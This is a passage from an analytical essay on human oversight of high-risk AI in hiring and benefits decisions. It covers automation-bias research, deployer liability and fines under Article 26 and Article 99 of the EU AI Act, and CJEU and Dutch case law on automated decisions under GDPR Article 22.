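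Earlier research also gives reason to doubt that people generally defer to machines. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) compared how participants responded to the same advice from an algorithm and from a human expert, and found no general automation bias. Gaudeul and colleagues cite this study among others on selective reliance, in which people follow advice that fits what they already believe. For example, a benefits official might scrutinise flags on claimants she trusts and accept flags on those she already suspects.

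The criticism is strongest against a deployer that knows its tool is biased and relies on human review to fix the problem. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, gender and nationality affected the generic AI's grades, and the results still disadvantaged women after human review. An employer that finds such a bias should stop using the tool or have the provider fix it before adding more reviewers. The employer will also struggle to blame a recruiter for missing errors if it had reason to expect that she would miss them.

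This evidence undermines the claim that a person's presence is enough, which *Beyond Automation*, a 2026 paper on medical responsibility, also rejects in its reading of Articles 14 and 26. But the evidence is not a good argument for removing the human. Wilson, Sim and colleagues expressly reject that conclusion because people contribute flexibility, accountability and moral capacity. An applicant may also need someone to hear an explanation that a CV would not contain.

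### What makes oversight work better or worse

More time should help reviewers catch errors, although none of the experiments above gave some reviewers more time than others. *Check the box!* (2023), an experiment on personnel selection, found that how thoroughly people verified the AI's output affected the quality of their decisions, and thorough checking takes time. AI may also lead people to spend less time on each case. The clinicians in the knee study took an average of 14 seconds per scan without AI and 9.4 with it. If an employer cuts reviewers' hours because the tool has made them faster, the reviewers may have too little time to catch the tool's errors.

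Explanations have been less useful than their advocates hoped. The Hospitalist describes a randomised study in which Jabbour and colleagues gave hospital clinicians in 13 American states written cases and AI predictions, some of them systematically biased. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) reports that the biased predictions made diagnoses less accurate, and that explaining how the AI had reached them did not solve the problem. The European hiring experiment suggests the same, since its participants could see that the generic AI marked women down, but it had no group without explanations and so cannot isolate their effect. A deployer should test whether an explanation screen helps its own staff reject wrong outputs before counting it as support.

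An overseer may do better if she forms her own view before she sees the system's. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested interfaces that made people think first, for example by asking for a decision before showing the AI's advice. These interfaces reduced overreliance compared with simple explanations, but people liked them less. A retailer's recruiter could grade a CV before seeing its ranking. The retailer would then have a record of how often the ranking changed her mind, and whether it changed for the better. This takes longer, so the retailer might do it only for a sample of applications or for borderline ones.

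The European professionals complained that they received no feedback on their own performance or the AI's. Such feedback is hard to give in hiring because an employer sees how the people it hires perform but learns nothing about those it rejects, so a recruiter may never find out that the tool wrongly rejected good applicants. The retailer could provide some feedback by interviewing a few applicants whom the tool ranked low and telling recruiters how those applicants did.

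Incentives affect which errors an overseer looks for. Participants in the European experiment earned money for choosing productive workers and reliable borrowers, but not for treating men and women equally. This, along with their loyalty to company policy, may help explain why their oversight did not prevent bias. A recruiter whose bonus depends only on how well her hires perform has no financial reason to look for discrimination.

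A human overseer adds most when she has information the system lacks. A benefits official who telephones a claimant may learn that two recorded addresses belong to separated parents. An official who sees only the tool's inputs has to do the tool's task better than the tool does. The European professionals thought they were better at judging "soft" qualities and individual circumstances, and Gaudeul and colleagues suggest exploring systems in which people override the AI only on factors that humans alone can judge. However, judgments about soft qualities can easily hide prejudice. A later reviewer can learn almost nothing from "poor cultural fit" as a reason for an override, whereas an official who overrides a flag because of a telephone call should be able to record what the claimant told her.

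### Testing and correcting the overseers

Recommendations for better oversight are more common than proof that they work. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, a 2026 review of existing reviews, found that those reviews generally proposed measures such as training, explainability and governance without pooling evidence of their effects. According to the review, some individual experiments have tested remedies. Deployers should therefore test each measure on their own staff.

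An employer could not rely on a short test of unconscious bias to show that its recruiters can resist biased advice. In the American hiring experiment, some participants took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status, before they saw the CVs. According to the abstract, this can increase the selection of candidates who do not fit the stereotype by 13%, but none of the pairwise comparisons was statistically significant, so the result is a trend worth testing further.

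A deployer can test an overseer directly by planting errors. The retailer could add fictional applicants to the recruiter's queue, including some good ones whom the tool appears to reject, and count how many of those she restores. No real applicant is harmed if she misses one. She should know that the retailer runs such tests, but not which applicants are fictional.

The retailer needs enough of these cases to estimate a recruiter's catch rate usefully. If she catches 14 of 20 planted errors, her observed rate is 70%, but her true rate could plausibly be between about 48% and 85%. Combining the results of several recruiters gives a more precise estimate for the team. Planted errors should also resemble real ones and be fairly rare, because a recruiter who finds an obvious mistake on every page will probably be more alert than usual.

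A better test also measures what the recruiter would have decided without the tool. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) asked nine radiologists to read 20 brain scans with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. The software had produced at least one false alarm in half of the cases. An employer could run a similar test with old job applications. If a recruiter spots a good applicant without the ranking but rejects him with it, the ranking may be misleading her. If she misses him both times, she may need more training or time.

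Override rates are easier to collect but harder to interpret. Suppose the tool rejects 900 applicants, 45 of them wrongly, and each of two recruiters reviews all 900 and restores 45. The first restores 36 of the wrongly rejected applicants and nine others. The second chooses at random and on average restores two or three of the wrongly rejected ones. Both have an override rate of 5%, even though the first corrected far more of the tool's errors.

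An employer should therefore have someone re-examine samples of both overrides and approvals. Gaudeul and colleagues propose reviewing overrides to detect bias and improve the system. The retailer might find that recruiters restore rejected men more often than equally qualified women. A sudden fall in the override rate is also worth investigating, because the tool may have improved or the recruiters may have stopped reading.

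Another remedy is to hide the AI's output where it is likely to mislead. Wang and colleagues estimated the effect of withholding the AI's diagnosis for 16 of the 200 knee scans, those on which it was more likely to mislead than to help. Misleading events would have fallen by 41.7% and corrections by only 3.2%. Total errors would have fallen by 8.6%, from 290 to 265. The researchers calculated these effects from the same readings they had used to find the risky range, so a new group of doctors might benefit less.

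*Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, a 2026 simulation study, found that suppressing predictions improved the combined performance of human and model when the human was better than the model. When the model was better, showing every prediction was preferable. A deployer would need to know whether the human or the model performs better on its own cases, and would normally need the provider's help to change what the system displays.

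These measures still leave some errors. Laux (2024) argues in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* that institutions should plan for fallible overseers, much as democracies limit and check the people who hold office. Among other principles, Laux proposes requiring overseers to justify their decisions, limiting their time in the role and having several people decide together. A benefits office could ask officials for written reasons, rotate them between teams and assign two of them to any decision that would stop a family's income.

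A second official helps only if she judges the claim independently. If each official catches half of the tool's errors and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss a quarter. If the same misleading score influences both, they may miss nearly half, almost as many as one official would miss alone. The second official should therefore read the file before she sees the score or her colleague's decision.

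Before a public agency starts using an algorithm, Green would require it to justify that use, provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and submit both to public review. The AI Act does not go that far, but it requires a benefits office to describe its oversight measures in its fundamental rights impact assessment. The office could add the results of a trial to that assessment, including the share of planted errors its officials caught and the time they had for each claim.

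## Why the Act does not accept the model, the vendor or the employee as an excuse

Even careful overseers miss some of a system's errors, so organisations that use high-risk AI will sometimes have to explain a wrong decision. They may blame the model that produced the output, the vendor that built it or the employee who approved the result. Any of these may have contributed to the error, but whether that excuses the organisation depends on what it means to be responsible.

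### Causing harm, owing a duty and paying for it

Responsibility can mean having caused an outcome, owing a legal duty or having to pay compensation. Suppose in 2028 the retailer's ranking tool misreads a career break and gives a good applicant a low score. The recruiter, who has 60 seconds for each application, confirms the rejection.

The low score, the vendor's design, the recruiter's click and the retailer's staffing plan all helped cause the rejection. A cause does not have to be a person, so it makes sense to call the model responsible in the way that ice is responsible for a fall.

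A legal duty has to belong to someone who can perform it. Article 26 gives its duties to the deployer, which here is the retailer. The retailer can breach them without causing harm, for example by assigning oversight to an untrained recruiter who happens to make no mistakes. It can also contribute to harm while complying with them.

Fining the retailer for breaching Article 26 does not compensate the applicant. Compensation depends mostly on laws other than the AI Act, under which an employer may have to pay for damage its staff cause even if its managers did nothing wrong.

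All three excuses rely on a claim about what caused the error to support a claim about who breached a duty, but the second claim does not follow from the first without further argument.

### "The model decided"

Set out in full, the retailer's argument might be:

1. The tool produced the low score that led to the rejection.
2. Nobody at the retailer chose that score or could have predicted it.
3. An organisation answers only for what its people chose or could have predicted.
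4. The retailer is therefore not responsible for the rejection.

The first two premises may be true, and the Act assumes that such things happen. Article 3 defines an AI system as one that can operate with "varying levels of autonomy" and that infers from its input how to generate outputs. An output that nobody chose is a normal feature of the technology the Act regulates, so it can hardly be a reason to exempt the user.

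The third premise does not help the retailer, because Article 26 covers choices its people did make. The article, as reproduced by the European Commission, requires deployers to take measures, assign people, monitor the system, keep logs and, in some circumstances, suspend use. An authority can ask why the retailer allowed 60 seconds per application without having to show that anyone there could have foreseen this particular score.

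The model cannot take over these duties either. The Act's duties apply to "operators", which Article 3(8) defines as providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. All of these are people or organisations. A model cannot hire a second recruiter, and an authority cannot fine it, so if the duty to organise oversight passed to the model, nobody would have to organise it.

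The retailer is still a deployer if an AI agent screens the applications, rejects people and writes the letters by itself. It might argue that it no longer "uses" the system in any real sense, but the Act's definition of a deployer refers to use under an organisation's authority and does not require a person to take each step. The more freedom the retailer gives the agent, the more it has to explain about how anyone was supposed to oversee it.

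### "The vendor built it"

This excuse is stronger because the vendor has legal duties and may have breached them. The retailer can say that the error came from the vendor's design and that the Act makes the vendor responsible for the design. Both statements may be correct, but the excuse also depends on the unstated assumption that if the vendor is at fault, the retailer is not.

In the amended text marked up by Osborne Clarke, Article 99(4) lists breaches of providers' obligations under Article 16 and of deployers' obligations under Article 26 as separate grounds for a fine, so a vendor's breach does not excuse the deployer. If a vendor sold a badly tested tool and a retailer gave its recruiter no time to check it, each has committed its own breach, and the authorities could fine both over the same rejected applicant.

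The retailer may also have a contract that makes the vendor "responsible for all compliance with the AI Act". Such a clause can decide who bears a cost, for example by requiring the vendor to pay for an investigation, retrain recruiters after an update or reimburse the retailer for a settlement. But it cannot release the retailer from Article 26, because the public authority that enforces the article is not a party to the contract. The Act expressly allows a provider's obligations to be reallocated by contract after a system is rebranded, but Article 26 has no similar provision.

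The vendor can still do much of the work, for example if the retailer pays it to supply qualified reviewers. But if the vendor sends students who have never recruited anyone, the retailer has assigned oversight to people without the necessary competence. The retailer may then have both a breach of Article 26 to answer for and a good claim against the vendor for breach of contract.

A vendor's promise may be worth less than it appears, even as a way to shift costs. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* analyses suppliers' promises to pay clients when an AI-assisted service and its human fallback both fail. The payment must cover the client's loss, but the supplier must be able to afford it and a court must be willing to enforce it. According to the paper, Austrian courts can reduce an agreed payment, but that protection is largely unavailable in German contracts between merchants. The paper also considers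 insurers' exclusions for generative AI from January 2026, which can leave a supplier to pay from its own capital alone.

The paper's figures come from a calibrated model, so they are not estimates of how vendors behave, but its practical point is sound without them. A retailer that accepts an unlimited indemnity from a start-up with €200,000 in the bank has shifted at most €200,000 of its risk. Some national courts may also refuse to enforce a promise to reimburse a regulatory fine, because reimbursement would weaken the punishment.

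### "Our employee approved it"

The retailer argues that the mistake is the recruiter's because she approved the rejection when she could have stopped it. The log may support this account, since it shows her name, the time and a click on "confirm".

However, Article 26(2) places duties on the retailer as the deployer, not on the recruiter. The retailer must ensure that she has the competence, training, authority and support needed for oversight, so if it blames her, the authority would naturally ask whether she had them. She lacked the necessary support because she had only 60 seconds per application, so blaming her would point the authority to evidence of the retailer's own breach.

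The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this way of assigning blame a "moral crumple zone" in the article *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator absorbs the blame when an automated system she had limited control over fails. This protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation that runs it.

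One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control. The pilots made mistakes, but years of automated flight had given them little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and the automation returned control to them at a very difficult moment. Their mistakes alone leave much of the crash unexplained.

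The recruiter is in a similar position if the retailer gives her final approval but not the means to use it well. Record-keeping can make this worse if the log shows who approved each rejection but not how many cases she had that day, because it then contains evidence against her but leaves out the evidence about her employer. The retailer could correct this by storing caseloads and staffing plans with the approvals.

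Legal rules can encourage organisations to create such roles. In their criticism of "humanwashing", Wilson and colleagues write that the European Commission's withdrawn proposal for an AI liability directive excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave organisations an incentive to claim that they had a human in the loop. Article 26(2) creates a better incentive, because a deployer gains little by naming an overseer if it cannot show that she was able to oversee the system.

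Elish's concept explains how blame can fall on the wrong person, but an overseer can still be at fault. Suppose the recruiter has five minutes per application, good training and the power to delay the letters, but still approves a hundred files without opening them. She has failed to do her job, and her employer may be entitled to discipline her under employment law.

The Act does not regulate such discipline. Article 2(11) allows member states to keep or adopt rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers, and allows collective agreements to do the same. A works agreement could, for example, bar the retailer from disciplining a recruiter for missing an error if her caseload exceeded an agreed limit.

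### Two data protection rulings

No court can yet have applied Article 26 to a deployer, so the closest guidance on these arguments comes from other laws. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has ruled on two similar defences under the GDPR. Neither case involved AI, and the rulings are only analogies for the AI Act. But they apply directly to the retailer's separate duties as a data controller, the GDPR's term for whoever decides why and how to process personal data.

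The CJEU's *Deutsche Wohnen SE v Staatsanwaltschaft Berlin* (2023) concerned a property company whose group held about 163,000 homes. Berlin's data protection authority found that the company had kept tenants' personal data, such as proof of identity and tax and health insurance records, without taking the measures needed to delete what it no longer required. In 2019 the authority fined it almost €14.4 million and imposed 15 smaller fines for data on particular tenants.

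A Berlin court closed the case. It interpreted German law to mean that an authority could fine a company only if it could attribute the offence to a natural person who represented the company or sat on one of its governing bodies. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow member states to impose this condition. Companies are liable for infringements by their directors, managers and anyone else who acts in the course of their business and on their behalf. An authority does not have to identify the individual before it fines the company.

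Under the ruling, an authority can fine a controller only for an intentional or negligent infringement, as Pingen (2024) explains in *ECJ Clarifies GDPR Administrative Fines*. According to PwC's *ECJ imposition of a fine only in case of wrongful infringement*, a controller is at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was infringing. Its management need not have committed the infringement or known about it.

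If the same approach applies to the AI Act, the retailer could not avoid a fine by showing that no single manager was to blame. Even if one manager bought the tool, another set the recruiter's hours and a third cancelled her training, the retailer as a whole would still have failed to provide proper oversight.

The analogy is weaker because Article 99(1) of the AI Act requires member states to lay down the rules on penalties. In *Deutsche Wohnen*, the CJEU relied on the fact that the GDPR itself sets the substantive conditions for fines and leaves member states no discretion over them. A member state might argue that the AI Act allows it to require an individual culprit.

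That argument would probably fail. Article 99(1) also requires penalties to be effective, proportionate and dissuasive, and the CJEU relied on the same requirement in the GDPR when it warned that the German condition could weaken fines on companies. Article 99(4) makes breaches of deployers' obligations subject to fines, and many deployers are companies. Those fines would not deter companies much if a company could escape them because it had spread a decision across five departments.

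The Act is less clear on whether a fine under Article 99 requires fault. Article 99(7) mentions intention and negligence only among the factors an authority considers, whereas Article 101, on fines for providers of general-purpose models, expressly refers to intentional or negligent infringements. An authority could argue from this contrast that Article 99 does not require fault. A deployer could reply that the CJEU required fault for fines under the GDPR, even though the GDPR does not expressly require it either. The deployer's reply seems fairer, but the text does not settle the matter.

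The other ruling, the CJEU's *GP v juris GmbH* (2024), concerns compensation and deals more directly with the excuse that an employee made the mistake. In November 2018, a German lawyer told the legal database company juris to stop using his data for marketing, apart from newsletters. He received two personally addressed leaflets in January 2019 and, after he complained, another in May.

The company said it had a system for handling objections. It blamed the delay either on an employee who had not followed instructions or on the excessive effort needed to act sooner. The CJEU held that a controller cannot avoid liability merely by relying on an employee's negligence, because it must ensure that its employees apply its instructions correctly. To escape liability, the controller must prove that no breach of its own data protection duties caused the damage.

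Article 32(4) of the GDPR requires a controller to take steps to ensure that people under its authority process data only on its instructions. Article 26(1) of the AI Act uses similar wording, requiring a deployer to take measures to ensure that it uses a system in accordance with the instructions for use. In both cases, issuing an instruction is only part of the duty. If the retailer tells its recruiter to read every CV in full but gives her a minute to do it, its own schedule makes the instruction impossible to follow.

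In *juris*, the CJEU applied a GDPR rule that presumes the controller's involvement unless the controller proves otherwise. Article 26 of the AI Act contains no such presumption, so the case does not settle who must prove what under the Act. A market surveillance authority that wants to fine the retailer will probably have to prove the breach itself, although the retailer's records and duty to cooperate should make this easier.

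### When the deployer has a good answer

Article 26 does not require deployers to guarantee correct outputs, so a deployer is not always in breach when its system harms someone, even though the three excuses fail.

Suppose a vendor's update causes the ranking tool to misread certificates from a few foreign universities. The instructions do not mention the problem, and the vendor does not know about it. Of 2,000 applicants in the next month, six hold such certificates, and the tool ranks all six too low. The retailer has given its recruiters enough time, and they restore four of the six. The monthly selection rates look normal because two wrongly rejected applicants barely affect them.

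The retailer has probably not breached Article 26, because it followed the instructions, assigned capable people, supported them and monitored the results. The two applicants have still suffered a loss, and data protection or non-discrimination law may give them a claim. The vendor may also have breached its own duties, for example by testing the update badly.

The evidence behind the three excuses helps the retailer because it supports the separate claim that the retailer did what Article 26 required. The logs can show that the scores changed on the day of the update, and the instructions can show that the vendor gave no warning. The recruiters' time stamps and test results can show that they were reviewing properly.

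The defence can also stop applying once the deployer learns of an error. Suppose one of the rejected applicants complains and the retailer discovers that the tool misread her certificate. If that discovery triggers the retailer's duty to suspend the tool, but the retailer waits three months for the vendor to investigate, it can blame the vendor for the original error but not for the delay.

The retailer may also have to report a serious incident. Under Article 3(49), serious incidents include infringements of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, as well as deaths, injuries and damage to property. If most people with the affected certificates belong to one ethnic group, the rejections may amount to unlawful indirect discrimination, which would very likely count.

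Monitoring is one of a deployer's duties, so it cannot defend itself by avoiding evidence of problems. If the retailer never compares selection rates and ignores complaints, it may truthfully say that it knew of no problem, but its ignorance would be evidence against it.

### How large the fines can be

Article 99, on penalties, has applied since August 2025, but an authority cannot fine anyone for breaching Article 26 until that article applies. The maximum fine will then be €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for the previous financial year, whichever is higher. The limit for prohibited practices such as social scoring is €35 million or 7%. A deployer that gives an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request risks a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1%.

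For small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), the lower of the two figures is the limit. The European Union's amending Regulation extended this rule in July 2026 to small mid-caps, which are companies that have outgrown the SME definition but are still fairly small. For them it covers breaches of Article 26 and misleading information, but not prohibited practices. The effect on four invented employers would be:

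| Employer | Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine under Article 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SME | €20 million | €0.6 million | €0.6 million |
| Small mid-cap | €120 million | €3.6 million | €3.6 million |
| Larger company | €300 million | €9 million | €15 million |
| Multinational | €2 billion | €60 million | €60 million |

Before the amendment, the small mid-cap in this table would have faced a maximum fine of €15 million. The company with a turnover of €300 million now faces the highest limit relative to turnover, at 5%.

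A subsidiary may not be able to rely on its own low turnover to limit a fine. In *Deutsche Wohnen*, the CJEU held that the percentage limit on GDPR fines depends on the turnover of the whole "undertaking", an economic unit that may include several companies. Article 99 of the AI Act also uses the word "undertaking", but the CJEU relied partly on a GDPR recital that refers to competition law, so an authority would have to argue that the word means the same in the AI Act.

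### What raises or lowers a fine

The figures in Article 99(4) are maximums, and the Act sets no minimum. Article 99(1) also allows member states to provide for warnings and non-monetary measures. Article 99(7) requires an authority considering a fine to take all relevant circumstances into account, and lists many of them.

Some factors concern the harm: how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected and how much damage they suffered. A rushed review of 900 applications is therefore worse than one of nine. The authority also considers any financial benefit. If the retailer paid for 15 hours of review when a proper one would have taken 75, it saved 60 hours of wages, and a fine smaller than that saving would not be a deterrent.

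The authority also looks at whether the deployer acted intentionally or negligently, what it did to reduce the harm, how well it cooperated and whether it reported the infringement itself. A retailer that finds the problem, stops the tool, reassesses the rejected applicants and reports itself should expect better treatment than one that waits for an inspector.

The excuses may help reduce the fine even if they failed as a defence. Article 99(7)(g) refers to the operator's "degree of responsibility", taking into account its technical and organisational measures. Suppose the vendor hid a serious weakness and the retailer's only failing was holding a training session two weeks late. The retailer has breached Article 26(2) but bears a small share of the responsibility, and the fine should reflect that. A recruiter's deliberate disobedience could also reduce the fine if the retailer had trained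 and supervised her properly.

The list also covers previous fines for the same infringement and for breaches of other laws through the same conduct. If a data protection authority has already fined the retailer over the same rejections, the market surveillance authority must take this into account when it sets its own fine, but it does not have to reduce the amount to zero.

### Duties missing from the list of fines

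Deployers may still face a penalty for ignoring Article 4, on AI literacy, or Article 27, on fundamental rights impact assessments, even though Article 99(4) does not list either one.

Article 99(1) requires member states to lay down penalties for "any infringement" of the Act by operators. It therefore covers a bank that never assesses how its credit scoring affects fundamental rights. Because Article 99(4) sets no amount for this breach, the penalty depends on national law and could be a fine in one country and a warning in another. The fine for misleading information might not apply, because it covers information given in reply to a request, whereas a deployer must submit the results of its impact assessment without being asked.

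The July amendments created an exception for operators under the direct supervision of the AI Office. Under Article 75c(4), the AI Office can fine them up to the limits in Article 99(4) for breaching any applicable provision, including those that Article 99(4) does not list. Suppose a technology company builds a hiring tool on its own general-purpose model and uses it to recruit staff. If it neglected AI literacy, it could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, while a retailer that bought the same tool and neglected the same duty would face only the penalty in its national law. This difference is hard to justify from the applicants' point of view.

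Public authorities are another special case, because Article 99(8) lets each member state decide to what extent its public bodies can be fined. A benefits office in one country might therefore face a large fine for an arrangement that leads only to an order or a reprimand in another. Article 100 sets separate limits for EU institutions, with a maximum fine of €750,000 for breaches other than prohibited practices. The duties under Article 26 apply to all these bodies, even where the possible fine is small or zero.

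### Who supervises deployers

Most deployers will answer to a national market surveillance authority. The EU's general regulation on market surveillance was written for products and the businesses that supply them, so Article 74(1) of the AI Act extends it to deployers. Which authority is competent depends on the organisation and on what it uses the system for:

| Deployer and use | Supervisor |
|---|---|
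| A retailer ranks job applicants with a tool it bought | The national market surveillance authority |
| A bank scores borrowers | Normally the national financial supervisor |
| A bank ranks job applicants | Probably the same authority as for the retailer |
| Police assess suspects, or a border agency assesses asylum claims | The data protection authority, or another body that meets equivalent conditions |
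| An EU institution ranks job applicants | The European Data Protection Supervisor |
| A technology company recruits with a tool built on its own general-purpose model | The AI Office |

The bank appears twice because Article 74(6) makes the financial supervisor responsible only for uses directly connected with financial services. That clearly includes lending but probably not hiring a cashier. Member states can choose a different authority for banks if they ensure coordination.

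When the AI Office supervises the vendor, the national authority can still investigate a deployer that blames the vendor's tool. Suppose the technology company in the last row also sells its tool to the retailer. The AI Office supervises the company as the provider, while the national authority supervises the retailer as the deployer. If the retailer tells the national authority that the model is defective, the authority cannot punish the company for it but can ask the AI Office to look into the matter. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act. Meanwhile, the national authority can continue to examine how the retailer organised its oversight.

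If an authority cannot complete an investigation of a high-risk system because it cannot get information about the underlying general-purpose model, Article 75(3) allows it to ask the AI Office for help. The AI Office then has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. The information could also help the retailer, for example by confirming that an undisclosed defect caused the low scores.

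Bodies that protect fundamental rights can use the same investigation. Under the amended Article 77, an equality body that needs documents produced under the Act can request them from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the provider or deployer where necessary. If rejected applicants complain to an equality body, the body could ask for the retailer's logs and any oversight records the retailer keeps under the Act. It could then compare the time each recruiter had with the number of CVs she was supposed to read.

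## When a machine's output counts as the decision under data protection law

A job applicant whom the retailer's ranking tool rejects today cannot yet rely on Article 26 of the AI Act. She may be able to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018 and restricts decisions that organisations leave entirely to software. The retailer could respond that a recruiter made the decision and the tool only gave advice, which is almost the reverse of blaming the model.

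### What Article 22 restricts

Article 22(1) of the GDPR covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Stopping someone's housing benefit has a legal effect, and rejecting a job application can be similarly significant. The article is worded as a right not to be subject to such decisions, but the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as *SCHUFA*, treats it as a prohibition. An organisation can therefore breach it even if nobody has objected.

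There are three exceptions. An organisation may take a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses special categories of data, such as health data.

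A retailer that can show a recruiter made the decision does not need an exception. It also avoids a specific duty to explain the system's logic, at least on the narrower reading of the GDPR. The rest of the GDPR still applies, including its rules on accuracy and fairness.

### The test for a human reviewer

The main guidance on this defence comes from the Article 29 Working Party, the former joint body of Europe's data protection authorities. It issued its guidelines on automated decisions (WP251) in 2017 and finalised them in February 2018. They are not binding, but courts and authorities use them.

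Under the guidelines, a decision is not solely automated if a person reviews the system's recommendation and takes account of other factors before deciding. The review must be meaningful, not "just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all relevant data. If someone routinely applies the system's output without influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. The organisation should record in its data protection impact assessment how far people are involved and at what stage.

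The retailer's recruiter has the authority and probably the competence to overturn a rejection, but with 60 seconds for each of 900 rejections, she can hardly consider all the relevant data in a three-page CV. A data protection regulator could therefore find that many of the rejections were solely automated, even though the log contains 900 human approvals.

"Actual influence" is better read as requiring that the reviewer formed her own judgement and would have changed the outcome if she had disagreed. Read literally, the phrase would count against a conscientious reviewer who always agrees with an accurate system. Her notes or her results on planted errors could help to prove that she meets this test.

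### A credit score that was already a decision

The *SCHUFA* case concerned a different version of the defence, in which the human decision-maker works for another company. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused a woman known as OQ a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase the data she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information to its contractual partners, who made the actual decisions.

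Hesse's data protection authority rejected her complaint, and she went to court. The German court asked the CJEU whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision. In December 2023 the CJEU held that it is one if the third party that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person.

The CJEU found that all three conditions were met. The word "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score, the calculation was automated, and the score affected OQ significantly because, as the German court had found, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain its logic, and the bank would generally lack the information to explain it.

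The ruling has limits. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that it was less clear whether the score was a decision than whether it was automated, and that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. An agency whose customers treat its score as one factor among many could argue that the ruling does not apply to it. Oddly, the agency's own duties therefore depend on how its customers use the score. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether German law validly authorised SCHUFA's activity under one of the exceptions, so the ruling does not ban credit scoring.

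It is also uncertain how far the ruling extends to an organisation that runs its own tool. The retailer both operates the ranking system and employs the recruiter, so an applicant does not face two companies that each blame the other. But the CJEU also relied on the score's "determining role", and an internal ranking can have that role too. According to DataGuidance, Hamburg's data protection authority published an opinion on the judgment the same day, saying that AI suggestions could count as decisions if they play a significant role in the process. "Significant" seems a looser standard than the CJEU's "draws strongly". Even on the CJEU's standard, the retailer would have little to distinguish its case from SCHUFA's if the recruiter confirmed almost every low ranking without reading the file.

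### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

Two Dutch courts reached opposite conclusions about Uber's defence that humans had reviewed its decisions. Uber had closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. It said that software had flagged suspicious activity and that a specialist team had then investigated, following internal protocols. According to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, two team members had to agree before Uber closed an account. The district court accepted that this was meaningful human intervention.

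On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in the cases of three of the four drivers. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber had not shown how its staff influenced those decisions. There was no evidence that Uber had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. TaxiPoint, a trade publication, reports that Uber had not made the qualifications of its Kraków staff clear either. The court was not convinced that the reviews were "much more than a purely symbolic act" (quoted in Fountain Court, 2023).

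The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, and the court found it sufficiently plausible that a person had really intervened. Uber described the same kind of procedure for all four drivers, so the outcome depended on evidence that someone had used it properly. WageIndicator's case summary *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples or figures showing that the team spoke to drivers before deciding whether to make a temporary block permanent.

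An interview is not always necessary, since the Article 29 Working Party does not require one and the Amsterdam court was assessing what Uber had proved in particular cases. But an employer that relies on a written rule requiring two reviewers should expect a court to ask what those reviewers did. The retailer would be in a better position if it could produce a recruiter's note of having phoned an applicant about a CV gap and then put the applicant back on the shortlist.

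The court decided two related cases on the same day, one against Uber and one against Ola, another ride-hailing company. Drivers wanted to know how the companies matched them with passengers, set fares and calculated the probability that a driver was committing fraud. The court granted most of their requests. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, Metikoš (2023) reports that the companies had to disclose the factors behind their decisions and the weight of those factors at an aggregate level, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons. Both companies argued that this information was a trade secret, but the court held that this could not justify withholding everything.

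Uber was slow to comply. In October 2023, a Dutch court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

A class action now tests whether Article 22 also covers the many small decisions that determine a driver's income. Stichting WIE International, the foundation that brought it, alleges in *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* that Uber sets pay and allocates rides without human intervention. According to a preliminary estimate the foundation commissioned, 48% of drivers in a Dutch dataset had come to earn less per hour, losing an average of €7,508 a year. A single badly paid ride hardly affects a driver significantly, so the foundation's case is stronger if a court considers the combined effect of thousands of them.

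### What an organisation has to explain

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in solely automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU ruled on what this means. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet indicated that she could not afford it. The information the agency later gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good. The agency said it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", which did not explain the refusal.

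An Austrian court found in 2019 that the agency had not told her enough, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the decision. The court that heard her next case appointed an expert, who thought the agency should disclose, among other things, its mathematical formula and the value it had given her for each factor. The agency objected that this would reveal trade secrets.

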